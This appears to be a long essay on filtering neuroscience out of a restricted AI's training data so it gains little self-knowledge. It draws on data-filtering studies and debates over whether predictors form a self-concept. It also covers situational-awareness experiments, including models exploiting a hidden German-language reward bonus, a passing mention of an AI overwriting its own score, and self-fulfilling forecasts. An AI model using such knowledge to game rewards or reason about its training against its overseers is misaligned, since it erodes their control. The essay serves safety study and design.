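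In simulations, Dujmović and colleagues added a small patch of pixels to each photograph so that the patch's location gave away the object's category. A network trained on these pictures learned to rely on the patch. For some arrangements of the patches, its similarity score with monkey IT was as high as that of a network trained on ordinary photographs. So a network and monkey IT can treat the same pictures as alike, by this measure, even though the network uses a cue that no monkey relies on.

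Experiments with altered pictures reveal other differences. When a picture has the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, people call it a cat, while many networks call it an elephant. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a network that learned to classify objects made of parts. When the experimenters swapped the upper and lower parts, people changed their answer but the network didn't.

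Bowers and colleagues also question whether the order of a network's layers matches the order of visual areas. They cite an fMRI study by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam in which early layers matched V1 well, but later layers did not show the match to higher areas that earlier work had reported.

The journal published the article with replies from other researchers, many of whom accepted part of the criticism. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) agreed that networks often reach human accuracy using strategies unlike people's. They showed that the problem was getting worse as networks got larger, but thought better data and learning methods could fix it. Slagter (2023) also largely agreed, and argued that networks that take in pictures passively will not capture how people's expectations and actions guide what they see. Op de Beeck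 and Bracci (2023) defended deep networks as a general framework that can be extended to cover individual psychological findings as well as the broad picture.

The most concrete defence came from de Vries and colleagues, who replied in a commentary printed with Bowers and colleagues (2023) that controlled tests of networks already existed. In their own tests, networks trained to recognise objects sorted colours into categories much like people's, while a network trained to tell types of scenes apart did not. Because they varied the training task, their result is better evidence that learning about objects shapes colour categories than a correlation would be. It shows that networks and people can group colours alike for a similar reason, but not whether they compute the categories in the same way.

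### What can be carried over

A network that reads about the brain could reasonably draw the following conclusions about itself:

- Its activations contain much of the information about word meaning that the language network does, if it is a language model. Confidence in this is high, although its ability to use words already implies most of it.
- Sentences that produce similar brain activity tend to produce similar activations. This is probably true, but the tendency is weak, as Parra's low similarity scores showed.
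- Its layers go through stages in the same order as the brain areas. Confidence is moderate for an image network and low for a language model.
- One of its units does the job of a particular patch of cortex. Confidence is very low, because the best-matching unit explains about half a percent of a voxel's variance.
- It reaches answers by the same steps as a person, or would keep the same abilities after damage. Brain scores give no real support for this. A language model that reads about patients who lost their language but can still do arithmetic has no good reason to think that its own arithmetic would survive too.

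## What neuroscience training says about networks, and what a filter can remove

A brain score reveals little about how a network works, but the paper that reports it usually also gives the network's number of layers, its training data and the layer that best predicted brain activity. An AI can learn these details whether or not the network resembles a brain.

Neuroscience can also reach an AI through its tasks and through raw data. If neuroscientists ask it to fit encoding models, it has to handle activations itself. If developers train it on brain recordings, the training changes its activations but gives it no written facts. A text filter removes only written facts, so the lab has to decide separately what to do about the tasks and the recordings.

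### Facts in the text

Some articles written for neuroscientists are largely about language models. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) discusses why models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex. Longer written words tend to have more sounds when spoken, so a model that represents word length can predict how the auditory cortex responds. When Toneva's group located and disrupted the information about word length inside a language model, the model could no longer predict auditory cortex activity.

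A language model trained on this essay could learn that models like it track word length, and that researchers can find and alter this information. It could also learn that nobody designed most of the strategies these models use, and that neuroscientists often don't know what the strategies are. This is knowledge about the kind of system the model is, and the part about researchers altering a model's internals is more sensitive than anything in a table of brain scores.

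Other papers reveal facts about how developers make language models. *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, by Gao, Ma and colleagues, uses people's eye movements and fMRI recordings to compare models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Earlier results conflict on whether instruction tuning helps models predict brain activity. Sourati and colleagues, summarising earlier studies, note that one group found that instruction-tuned models predicted the language network better on three datasets, while another found no advantage for two such models when people read naturally.

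Both sides of the dispute accept that developers first train a model on text and then change its behaviour with further training. That fact matters more to the lab than the dispute itself. An AI would need to know something like it before it could reason about its own training, and almost any paper on the subject will mention it in the introduction.

### Working with activations

The restricted AI needs some working knowledge of a language model's layers and activations to build an encoding model for neuroscientists. Training it on many such tasks will teach it this, even if developers have removed every paper on the subject.

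The risk is greater if the AI has programming tools and a copy of its own weights. It could then locate a piece of information in itself, disrupt it and see what changes, as Toneva's group did with a language model. This would give it measurements of its own internals, but not access to its own states. A radiologist who looks at a scan of her own head learns about her brain the same way she learns about a patient's, and she has to know that the scan is hers.

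The lab can control this with permissions. It can withhold the AI's own weights and have an ordinary program extract the activations and give them to the AI in a table with columns named "predictor 1", "predictor 2" and so on. The AI can fit the regression just as well without knowing that the numbers came from a language model. This would not work for research that depends on interpreting the layers, such as Toneva's, so the lab would have to leave that research to people or another AI.

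### Training on brain recordings

Brain-tuning means adjusting a trained network's own weights, and not only the regression, so that it predicts brain activity better.

In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tuned three families of speech models, each with about 90 million parameters, on fMRI recordings from eight people. Each person had listened to 27 stories, or 6.4 hours of audio, during scanning. The model received the last 16 seconds of sound, and a linear layer used the average of its outputs over that window to predict the responses of 30,000 to 50,000 reliable voxels. The researchers adjusted the linear layer and most of the model to reduce the squared error of these predictions. They trained on 24 stories, used two to decide when to stop, and kept one for testing.

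Tuning raised the brain score in language areas by 30% for two of the three families. All three relied less on simple features of sound when predicting those areas, and they improved at nearly every task the researchers tried, apart from recognising emotions. Tuning on shuffled recordings did not bring these gains, so the match between the sound and the brain activity must have mattered. In *BrainWavLM* (2025), another speech model's final layers also came to represent more about meaning and less about sound.

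The target in this training is a list of voxel responses, so nothing in the training describes a network or states that language models have layers. A network can become more like a brain without acquiring any belief about brains or networks. It can also become less like a brain and still predict text well, as the models in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* did.

Brain recordings could, however, teach an AI about people. *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (2025) describes an audio and video model that researchers tuned on brain recordings of people watching the sitcom *Friends*. The recordings came from an area important for social processing, and the model improved at a related social task. *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs* describes an attempt to improve moral reasoning with fMRI data, but the results were inconclusive. The evidence that brain recordings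 teach a network about people is therefore thin, but a lab that wants an AI without models of humans has some reason to leave out recordings like those in the *Friends* study.

Researchers have so far brain-tuned mostly fairly small models. According to *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), the largest that earlier researchers had updated with brain data had about 10 billion parameters. In *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*, Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025) tuned language models on the brain activity of bilingual people, because earlier findings had been limited to English. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that tuning on several people at once cut the fMRI data needed from a new person to a fifth. A lab is unlikely to brain-tune its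 AI by accident, because that takes hours of recordings matched to the exact stimuli and a training set-up built for the purpose.

### Molecular, systems and cognitive neuroscience

The lab could admit only some fields of neuroscience, starting with those furthest from human psychology. Molecular neuroscience, which studies the proteins and genes of nerve cells, would come first. Systems neuroscience, which studies how circuits of neurons work, often in animals, would come next, and cognitive neuroscience last. Ranking the fields by how much they reveal about artificial networks seems to give a different order, mainly because of vision, so a single cut-off might not keep out both models of humans and self-knowledge.

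Molecular work makes up a large part of the field. *The evolving landscape of neuroscience* sorts 461,316 articles published between 1999 and 2023 into 175 groups by topic. The largest group is about the mechanisms of nerve pain, fourteen are about Alzheimer's disease, and nine are about Parkinson's. When artificial networks appear in this kind of work, they are usually tools. Digital Watch's *AI is reshaping neuroscience research* reports that NeuroInverter, for example, predicts which ion channels a neuron has. These channels are the pores that carry the neuron's electrical signals. A paper about such a tool has to describe a network, but there is no reason for it to compare the network with a mind.

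Systems neuroscientists often study networks. The Simons Foundation's *Keywords at Cosyne* (2022) analyses 4,400 abstracts from a leading conference in computational and systems neuroscience. It reports that artificial networks became a popular way to model neural systems, but doesn't give the share of abstracts that use them.

Vision papers in particular can teach an AI a good deal about how training shapes a network and almost nothing about human psychology, such as how people bargain or lie. For example, *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) found that networks trained to sort pictures into as few as eight broad categories matched human and monkey brains at least as well as a network trained on 1,000 categories. In V1, the monkeys' primary visual cortex, an untrained network matched best. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*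 (2026) describes a winning entry in a contest to predict activity in the mouse visual system, a network with 17.8 million parameters whose score rose and fell as training continued.

Some areas of cognitive neuroscience depend on artificial neural networks more than others. Research on language now relies heavily on language models, while research on emotion or social judgement focuses much more on people and often doesn't need networks.

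| Field | Human psychology | Networks as models of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular | Very little | Rare |
| Systems, especially vision | Little | Common |
| Cognitive: language | Some | Common |
| Cognitive: emotion, decisions, social judgement | A great deal | Less common |

These entries are rough judgements, because nobody seems to have measured either column. The closest evidence is *Quantitative Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Integration in Neuroscience* (2025), which covers a sample of about 50,000 papers. From 2015 to 2022, papers that mention AI grew by 10% to 18% a year in computational neuroscience, brain imaging and neuroinformatics (the field that organises neuroscience data). In cognitive and behavioural neuroscience they levelled off from 2013. This fits the idea that papers closer to psychology don't have the most material about networks. But the analysis counts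 networks used as tools together with those used as models of the brain, and it has no category for molecular work.

A lab worried only about human models could therefore admit the vision papers and leave out the research on emotion, while a lab worried only about self-knowledge might do the opposite. A lab worried about both could admit mainly molecular and cellular work, which still includes much of the research on Parkinson's.

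Dopamine research is an exception. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have compared the firing of dopamine neurons with a quantity from reinforcement learning, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. A paper can explain this fully without mentioning an artificial network. Yet in the story of the AI that overwrites its own score, an understanding of reinforcement learning made the plan possible. So the lab's most sensitive papers may be about the neurons it wants the AI to study, and a filter that looks for mentions of artificial networks would let them through.

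### How many papers discuss networks

There appears to be no published count of neuroscience papers that describe artificial networks or compare them with brains. The closest figure comes from *Putting 50 years of neuroscience on the map* (2025), in which the neuroscience news site The Transmitter analyzed nearly 350,000 abstracts. "Deep learning", the use of networks with many layers, first appeared as a topic in 2014 and had reached 1.5% of the abstracts from 2024, compared with 4.7% for Parkinson's disease.

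The share of papers that mention deep learning must be higher than 1.5%. According to The Transmitter's *FAQ for ‘State of Neuroscience 2025’ interactive map*, a language model picked out about ten key topics from each abstract, so passing mentions did not count. But the share that compares networks with brains could be lower than 1.5%, because many papers use deep learning only to analyse data. The analysis also leaves out machine-learning conferences and general journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, where many papers comparing the two appear. The lab could avoid many of these papers by taking its neuroscience from specialist journals.

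The lab could also do the missing count itself. The data and code behind The Transmitter's *Track major trends in neuroscience* (2025) are public, but the lab would need the papers' full text to catch passing mentions. If staff read a random sample of 1,000 papers and found 50 that discuss networks, they could estimate the share at 5%, with a margin of error of a little over one percentage point.

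### BrainGPT and BrainBench

The lab also needs to know how good an AI can get at neuroscience, and whether anyone has checked what such an AI knows about itself. The best-known example of an AI trained in neuroscience is BrainGPT, a language model that Luo, Rechardt and colleagues tuned on neuroscience papers for *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024).

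They tested it on BrainBench, a set of recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each abstract comes in two versions, the original and one with a changed result. The altered version might swap the roles of two brain regions or replace "increases" with "decreases". The test covers five subfields of neuroscience: behavioural and cognitive; cellular and molecular; systems and circuits; neurobiology of disease; and development, plasticity and repair. Experts wrote 200 of the items, and GPT-4 wrote another 100.

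The language models didn't answer in words. The researchers calculated the perplexity of each version, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, and counted the less surprising version as the model's choice. For a text of t tokens, where the model gives token i the probability pᵢ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ log pᵢ)

If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4. If a changed result lowers the last probability to 0.008, the perplexity rises to 10, so the original counts as the model's choice because its perplexity is lower.

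Guessing would give 50%. The 171 human experts averaged 63.4% and the models 81.4%. Human accuracy was still only 66.2% when the researchers counted only experts who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on an item. The models did better than the experts in every subfield. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences with the changed results, so they were also using the background and methods.

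BrainGPT began as Mistral-7B, a general model with about 7 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues trained it further on 1.3 billion tokens from 100 journals, covering 2002 to 2022, and its accuracy on this test rose by 3%. The small gain suggests that the model's general training had already covered most of the neuroscience the test requires.

The most interesting model for the lab is a fairly small one that the researchers trained from scratch on the neuroscience literature alone, as a check against memorised answers. The paper mentions it only briefly, but it also beat the experts. This model is close to a restricted AI, and its performance suggests that a model can become good at predicting neuroscience results without reading novels or chat logs. It had probably read brain–network papers, though, since the paper mentions excluding only preprints and the BrainBench items.

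Luo and colleagues didn't report testing any of these models for self-knowledge. BrainBench can't measure it, because it only compares the probabilities of two abstracts. The test prompt also told each model that it was a neuroscientist. BrainGPT therefore shows that neuroscience training can produce expertise, but not whether the training taught the model anything about systems like itself, or whether the model would apply such facts to itself.

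The method could still help the lab estimate how much filtering would harm the model's usefulness. Luo and colleagues suggest changing the training data, for example by adding psychology, and measuring the effect on BrainBench. The lab could train one small model on all of its neuroscience data and another on the same data without the brain–network papers. If the two scored equally well on the disease items, leaving the papers out would do little harm to the Parkinson's project.

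### What filters have removed so far

Developers have good evidence that they can keep a specialised subject out of a language model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that might help someone build a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the filtering.

Their filter had up to two stages. First, a language model compiled a list of keywords from about 24,000 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these keywords and went straight into the training data. The strict version discarded all the rest, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the looser version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the final stage of training and restored many of them, reducing the share removed there from 9.36%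 to 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

When the filtered models had to judge possible answers one at a time, they did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject, but their general abilities did not suffer. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. After 10,000 training steps, the models were still substantially resistant to relearning it, whereas a few hundred steps usually undo safeguards that developers add after training.

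The filter failed when O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models an abstract containing the answer. The models used the abstract and did well. If a neuroscientist asks the restricted AI to summarise a paper on brain networks, the AI will have those facts for as long as the paper is in its context. The lab therefore has to control what the AI reads during use as well as in training.

O'Brien and colleagues also guess that filters seem to work on precise facts that occur in few documents, and less well on tendencies such as toxic language, which take no special knowledge. The knowledge at issue here includes both rare and common facts. For example, few documents mention that a certain middle layer of GPT2-XL predicts the language network best, but an enormous number make it obvious that computers can process language.

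Removing whole documents also discards useful text when the unwanted part is short. A paper on Parkinson's might compare the basal ganglia, deep brain structures affected by the disease, with a deep network in one paragraph of the discussion. A document filter has to either keep that paragraph or remove the whole paper. Rathi and Radford developed their token-level filter for this kind of problem. They cite the language model GPT-2, which learned some French from fragments left in the English documents it was trained on.

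They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered medical tokens in two ways, either letting the model read the tokens without learning to predict them or replacing them with a placeholder. With placeholders, the largest model did only as well on medical text as an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less computing. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and answered health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the ordinary model. They were not noticeably worse in other subjects, including biology.

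Text about neural networks would be harder to filter out than text about medicine because neuroscientists use many of the same words for brains. The cortex has layers, neurons show activation, researchers study attention, and a "neural network" in a neuroscience journal is often a group of living cells. A keyword list would flag much of the field. A classifier that uses the surrounding words should do better, but it will make more mistakes than it would with drug names. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work if developers set it to remove anything doubtful, though this also removes more harmless text.

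Of these experiments, only the one by Tice and colleagues filtered text about AI. Their blocklist targeted general discussion of AI and unfriendly portrayals of intelligent machines, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.30% of the main training data and 7.88% of the data for the last stage. The researchers replaced the removed text by repeating some of the remaining documents. After the same further training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven tests of general ability, and the unfiltered model averaged 49%.

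Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%, and from 40% to 22% on a separate set of questions drawn from textbooks. These numbers measure what a model chooses when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. They don't show whether it knew less about how AIs work, or whether it would have recognised itself as an AI without the prompt. The filter was also designed to leave basic knowledge about AI in place. A lab that copied this blocklist would remove a lot of science fiction and commentary, but might keep a technical paragraph about the layers of a language model.

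### Whether 250 papers are few enough

Suppose the lab has 100,000 neuroscience papers, of which 5,000 discuss artificial networks. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the others would remove 4,750 network papers and miss 250. It would also remove 2,850 of the 95,000 harmless papers, so more than a third of the papers it removed would be harmless.

The 2,850 papers flagged by mistake may not be a random selection. A filter for network content will tend to flag papers that use networks as tools. Digital Watch mentions algorithms that detect walking problems in smartphone videos, and difficulty walking is a common symptom of Parkinson's, so the lab could lose some of the papers it most wants. Staff or a better classifier could reread the 7,600 flagged papers and restore the useful ones, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their second stage. Rereading will not find the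 250 papers that the filter missed.

If a stricter setting caught 99% of the network papers but wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, 50 network papers would remain and the lab would lose 9,500 harmless ones. Compared with the looser setting, this would remove 200 more network papers but also 6,650 more harmless ones.

Whether 250 is few enough depends on how often the papers repeat a fact, because the filter removes most of the details but leaves facts that many papers repeat. If the filter misses each network paper with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, a finding that appears in only one paper has a 95% chance of being removed. A finding that appears in ten has about a 40% chance of surviving in at least one, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.40. A fact that appears in 1,000 of the papers, such as that language models are trained to predict the next word, will survive in about 50.

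The misses won't really be independent either. The filter will mostly miss papers that mention networks briefly or in unusual words, and these probably contain less about networks than the ones it catches, so 250 missed papers are less worrying than they sound. A token filter could remove more of what remains by cutting stray sentences about networks from papers that are mainly about something else.

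The experiments suggest that the 250 remaining papers would teach the AI few specialised facts. If each paper has about 10,000 tokens, they total 2.5 million. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted training on more than 100 times as much text, all of it on the forbidden subject. But commonplace facts are easier to learn, and GPT-2 learned some French from the small amount in its training data.

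It also seems unlikely that 250 papers would change how the AI behaves. Tice and colleagues did change behaviour with documents that made up less than a thousandth of the training text, added at the very end. But those documents still came to 500 million tokens, and they repeatedly described AIs making the same sort of choice. Before any further training, their models responded more strongly to documents added late than to documents spread throughout, so the lab would be wise to mix its neuroscience into the main stage of training instead of saving it for last.

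So 250 is probably few enough to keep out the detailed findings about how language models process sentences, but it is too many to keep the AI from learning that language models exist. For that, the lab would have to get close to zero in every subject it admits, which would be much harder in computer science than in neuroscience.

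## Whether the model would recognise itself in what it learned

Suppose the filter misses a paper, and the restricted AI learns from it that language models carry much of the same information about word meaning as the human language network. The AI learns something about itself only if it reasons as follows:

- Language models carry much of the information about word meaning that the language network does.
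- I am a language model.
- So I carry much of that information.

The AI can learn the premise about language models in general from neuroscience, but not that it is itself a language model. Even a paper about this AI, with its name in the title, would not be enough unless the AI knew that the name was its own.

The philosopher John Perry argued in 1979 that some beliefs need the word "I", which he called an essential indexical, because no description of the believer can replace it. In the same year, David Lewis imagined two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and no further facts of this kind could tell him, because each already knows every fact about their world, including where both gods live and what they do.

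Which findings an AI can apply to itself also depends on how specific its belief about what it is. If it believes only that it is a computer program, it can apply almost nothing in a brain–network paper. Believing that it is a language model is enough to apply the findings about word meaning, but to apply those about middle layers, it must also believe that it has layers. If its prompt just calls it an "AI assistant", it would have to infer these facts from knowledge of how developers usually build AI assistants.

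### Where "I am a language model" could come from

The easiest source to control is the system prompt, the text that developers place before a user's messages. The lab can write a prompt that describes the task, such as predicting which compounds will reach the brain, without mentioning the model.

Users are harder to control. A neuroscientist who types "Which of your layers would best predict this voxel?" tells the AI that it has layers and that they might predict brain activity. The AI should lose this information when the conversation ends, unless the lab later trains it on the transcripts.

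Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taken out of context* that developers also train chatbots after the main stage of training, partly by rewarding them for accurate statements about themselves. The researchers thought chatbots of the time knew much more about their own situation than models trained only on text, though it was unclear how much new knowledge the extra training added. They also thought this kind of self-knowledge might be easier for developers to control than self-knowledge that emerged by itself in the main stage. A lab that doesn't need a chatbot can leave this training out.

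The AI's own work may end up in its training data. If the AI helps to find a drug target, the researchers will probably name it in their methods section, and its developer may train the next version on that paper. The new version would then know that a certain AI helped to find the target, but it would still need a reason to think that it was that AI.

The most worrying possibility is that the AI works out what it is from its training data, without being told. In an appendix they call speculative, Berglund and colleagues describe how this could happen. Suppose the data include the code that developers used to prepare a very similar dataset, and the code shows that they removed any document that matched an earlier one for 2,000 tokens. A model that realised it was reading such a dataset could make slightly better predictions, because once a document had matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens,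 the next token would have to be different. The model might also notice that its data come mostly from American websites of the 2020s, which would be an odd selection of human writing for it to be reading unless it was a language model.

A restricted AI's data would be much odder, with thousands of papers on dopamine and no novels. If the AI had also read about proposals to train AIs on science alone, it would have a strong hint about what it was. The lab should therefore keep such proposals, and any description of its own filter, out of the training data. The hint might still have no effect. Berglund and colleagues note that a model can learn the same regularities from many examples without any theory of where its data came from, and it may well learn them this way before it forms such a theory.

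### Byrnes's oracle

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* is the most direct attempt to design a system that never takes this step. Byrnes imagined the oracle running on a supercomputer in Mexico. It might learn from news stories that an AI project was using this supercomputer, but it would not conclude "that project is me", because its model of the world would have no "me" in it. Byrnes claimed that no amount of third-person information implies a first-person point of view, much as Hume held that no set of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be.

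Such a system doesn't recognise questions as addressed to it, so its operators have to search its model of the world for answers. To find a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, they would have a program search for the most likely course of events in which somebody discovers one. Once newspapers had reported the oracle's earlier successes, the program might return a course of events in which scientists in Mexico ask their oracle. Byrnes therefore suggested searching for one in which the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle.

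In the discussion that followed, Shah accepted that a system like this would probably be safe but said that nobody knew how to build one. Knowing that it affects the world often helps a predictor, so training may produce that knowledge even if developers don't want it. Shah also saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would lack a concept of itself.

Byrnes then corrected one of the original examples, a computer with unlimited power that searches for the best way to predict everything on the internet. Byrnes had claimed that its model of the world would never include the statement that it was such a computer, but conceded that the prediction program selected by the search might have a concept of itself. The lab's engineers face the same difficulty, because they understand the procedure that adjusts the weights but can infer little from it about what the finished network represents.

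About two weeks later, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes called self-unawareness unnecessary for a safe oracle and possibly harmful to its abilities, since a system may reason better if it can track how it came to believe something. He later lost enthusiasm for systems trained only to predict, because he had come to think that general intelligence probably requires reinforcement learning. That makes the original idea harder to save, since an ordinary reinforcement-learning system represents its own actions as special and so, by Byrnes's definition, has a concept of itself.

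By 2021 Byrnes regarded the term "self-awareness" as his biggest mistake. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* describes a network that learns to predict a video and, at each frame, must also predict its own activations from the previous frame. It would probably learn some of the patterns in its activations and keep failing to predict others. The network would be "self-aware" in a sense, but it might never do anything to change what it will have to predict next. He now thought the important question was whether a system chooses its operations for their effects outside the computation.

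That is reassuring about an AI that fits encoding models to its own activations, but Byrnes found no firm barrier between the two kinds of system. Some people think the universe may be a simulation, and Byrnes supposed that a few of them have tried to influence whoever is running it. If they are right, they went from modelling their world to acting on something outside it that they had never observed.

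### Maxwell and Hubinger on the predictor's "ego"

Byrnes assumed that a predictor would not acquire a first-person view by itself. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, defended a similar assumption, and Hubinger disputed it in the comments.

They discussed the Predict-O-Matic, a prediction-only AI from a story by Abram Demski. Maxwell thought that its model of the world might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, but that it would treat this machine like any other object. Its designers would probably have to write special code to give the machine special status, which Maxwell called an "ego".

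Hubinger replied that training could produce an ego without special code, because machine learning favours simple solutions. A predictor needs information about how to make predictions. If it also has a separate description of how the Predict-O-Matic makes predictions, it stores the same information twice. It would be simpler to use the prediction machinery both to make predictions and to model the Predict-O-Matic.

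Maxwell answered that training data rarely describe the system in training. People don't understand neurons just because they have brains, and a novice neuroscientist has to learn about their own brain by observation. Maxwell thought a predictor likewise has to learn about itself by observation.

Hubinger pointed out that people have very good models of themselves without knowing any neuroscience, and connect those models with their own actions. The argument was about a predictor whose data contain enough information about it that it has to form some model of itself. Without any such information, it would have no reason to model itself.

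Maxwell then asked where the duplicate information was, since a program that compresses files has no special advantage when it compresses its own source code. Hubinger answered that the duplication was in the trained network rather than the data. Nobody writes a separate prediction component for a network such as GPT-2, so its weights must contain everything it has learned about how to predict. If they also contain a description of how it predicts, they hold the same information twice.

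Maxwell accepted that a network could easily learn to predict its own predictions, but denied that this would make it aware of itself as an entity. Maxwell argued that if someone hid some of its weights and asked it to work them out from the others, it would do terribly. Hubinger replied that the network didn't need to understand its weights, only its own way of predicting. Maxwell then compared the predictor to someone who keeps seeing a stapler around the office. They can assume that all staplers work alike without thinking that there is only one. To conclude that they are seeing the same stapler, they have to notice it as an object each time. Maxwell argued that a predictor may never notice its own machinery, but Hubinger still disagreed.

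Hubinger's argument assumes that the data describe the predictor's way of predicting in some detail, because otherwise merging the predictor's model of that process with the process itself would save little. It also assumes that training finds the simpler solution. Its most doubtful assumption is that shared machinery amounts to an ego. If two identical predictors read each other's output, each could save space by using its own machinery to predict its twin, without believing that it was the twin.

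Maxwell's view depends on the predictor never representing its own machinery as a distinct thing. That is plausible for a system that only reads old text, but much less so once a user asks it about "your layers".

Hubinger's argument hardly applies to papers comparing brains with neural networks. The finding that middle layers best predict the brain's language network doesn't describe how a language model chooses its next word, so the AI can't save space by merging it with its prediction machinery. The argument would apply better to text written by similar language models. Berglund and colleagues suggest that such text may be unusually easy for a model to predict, because the model can draw on its own workings.

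An AI that never identifies itself can still cause one of the problems associated with self-awareness. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell described how a predictor could drift towards self-fulfilling forecasts because its earlier forecasts come back as data. Suppose 10% of pharmacies would normally run out of a Parkinson's drug, but patients stock up when they see a forecast, which adds half the forecast figure to the shortage. The AI first forecasts 10%. When health officials ask again, it takes the reaction to that forecast into account and answers 15%, then 17.5%, and so on towards 20%. A forecast of 20% comes true, although the figure would have been 10% without any forecast. The AI needs to know only that somebody published a forecast. Maxwell's remedy was to ask what would happen if everyone ignored the prediction, which here gives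 10%.

### Experiments on applying learned facts

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the term "situational awareness" for the skill of identifying which abstract knowledge is relevant to oneself and using it to choose actions. The paper predicted that the most capable systems would get better at this. Berglund and colleagues tested one component of the skill, the ability to act on a fact from training that the prompt doesn't repeat.

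They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin answers in German, for example, and Aardvark answers with a country's international calling code. They trained language models further on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of these seven doing their tasks. They then asked 100 questions per chatbot and counted how often the model did that chatbot's task. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

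| What the model read | Cue in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the chatbots | Chatbot's name | 2% |
| One description per chatbot, repeated 300 times | Chatbot's name | At most 6% |
| 300 paraphrases of each description | Chatbot's name | 17% |
| Paraphrases, plus separate documents on who made each chatbot | An alias, such as "Latent's AI assistant" | 9% for the best model |

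Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference between 2% and 6% to noise in the marking, so the model probably learned nothing it could act on from the 300 identical copies, but it did from the paraphrases. This is a problem for the lab, because a filter is best at removing rare details and leaves the well-known facts that many researchers state in many ways. If the result carries over to ordinary training, those are also the facts a model can most easily act on.

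With the alias, the model had to combine two documents, one stating that the company Latent made Pangolin and the other that Pangolin answers in German. An AI whose prompt calls it an "AI assistant" has a similar task if the papers it has read discuss only "transformers".

The order in which a fact was stated mattered too. A model trained on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not produce the name when asked who the mayor was. This might also make it harder for a model to identify itself. It could know that language models predict the next word, yet fail to get from "something that predicts the next word" to "language model".

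Another experiment tested how such facts affect reinforcement learning. The researchers asked models how Pangolin would review various films. A positive review earned up to 1 point and an answer in German earned 10, but the prompts were in English and never mentioned German. After 500 training steps, models that had read about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time and averaged a reward of 9.16. Models that had read the same material without the descriptions of Pangolin never discovered the bonus and averaged about 0.95. So a few sentences read earlier can determine how a system pursues reward, the kind of effect the lab fears from papers on reinforcement learning.

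But in all these tests the prompt gave the chatbot's name or an alias, so the model never had to work out which chatbot it was. The prompts in the experiment by Tice and colleagues likewise told the models that they were AIs. These results show that a model can apply what it has read about a kind of system once someone has told it which kind is relevant. They are not evidence that a model would identify itself as a language model without being told.

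The lab shouldn't take comfort from the low scores either. The models came from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families, which are far weaker than those of 2026, and accuracy rose with model size in both families. A model that can write out its reasoning should find the task easier still, because it can recall a finding in one sentence and apply it to itself in the next, though overseers could then read both. It is prudent to assume that a current AI will apply whatever it has learned about language models to itself as soon as it believes it is one.

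Models can also learn about themselves without reading about models like them. Research on "behavioural self-awareness", such as *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), studies what models can describe of their own learned behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. Removing neuroscience papers would not prevent either kind of self-knowledge.

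### An AI that overrates its likeness to a brain

The AI could also identify itself correctly but draw a false conclusion about its own cognition. Suppose it is 95% confident that it is a language model and, after reading enthusiastic papers, 90% confident that language models process sentences by the same steps as people. It will then be about 86% confident that it processes sentences this way itself. If the evidence supports only 5% confidence that language models work this way, it should be about 5% confident that it does. With the same 90% confidence about language models, an AI that was only 20% confident of being one would reach 18%, so better self-identification makes this mistake worse.

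The AI would make the same mistake with other findings about brains, because neuroscience contains so many. It might read that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal unexpected reward and that animals work to obtain reward, and conclude that it wants reward too. If the lab's staff then asked what it wanted, it would give a fluent answer based on that research.

A false belief of this kind could become partly true if the AI acted on it. Byrnes saw a similar risk even for an oracle with no concept of itself. If an oracle in Mexico came to believe that the oracle in Mexico was manipulative, without knowing that it was that machine, it would predict manipulative answers and its operators would receive them. Byrnes thought this very unlikely because such a specific error would have no source. But a belief that language models are like people has an obvious source, and people manipulate one another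 and want to go on living. The restricted AI has some protection, because an AI that has read only physiology would know of few human motives to imitate.

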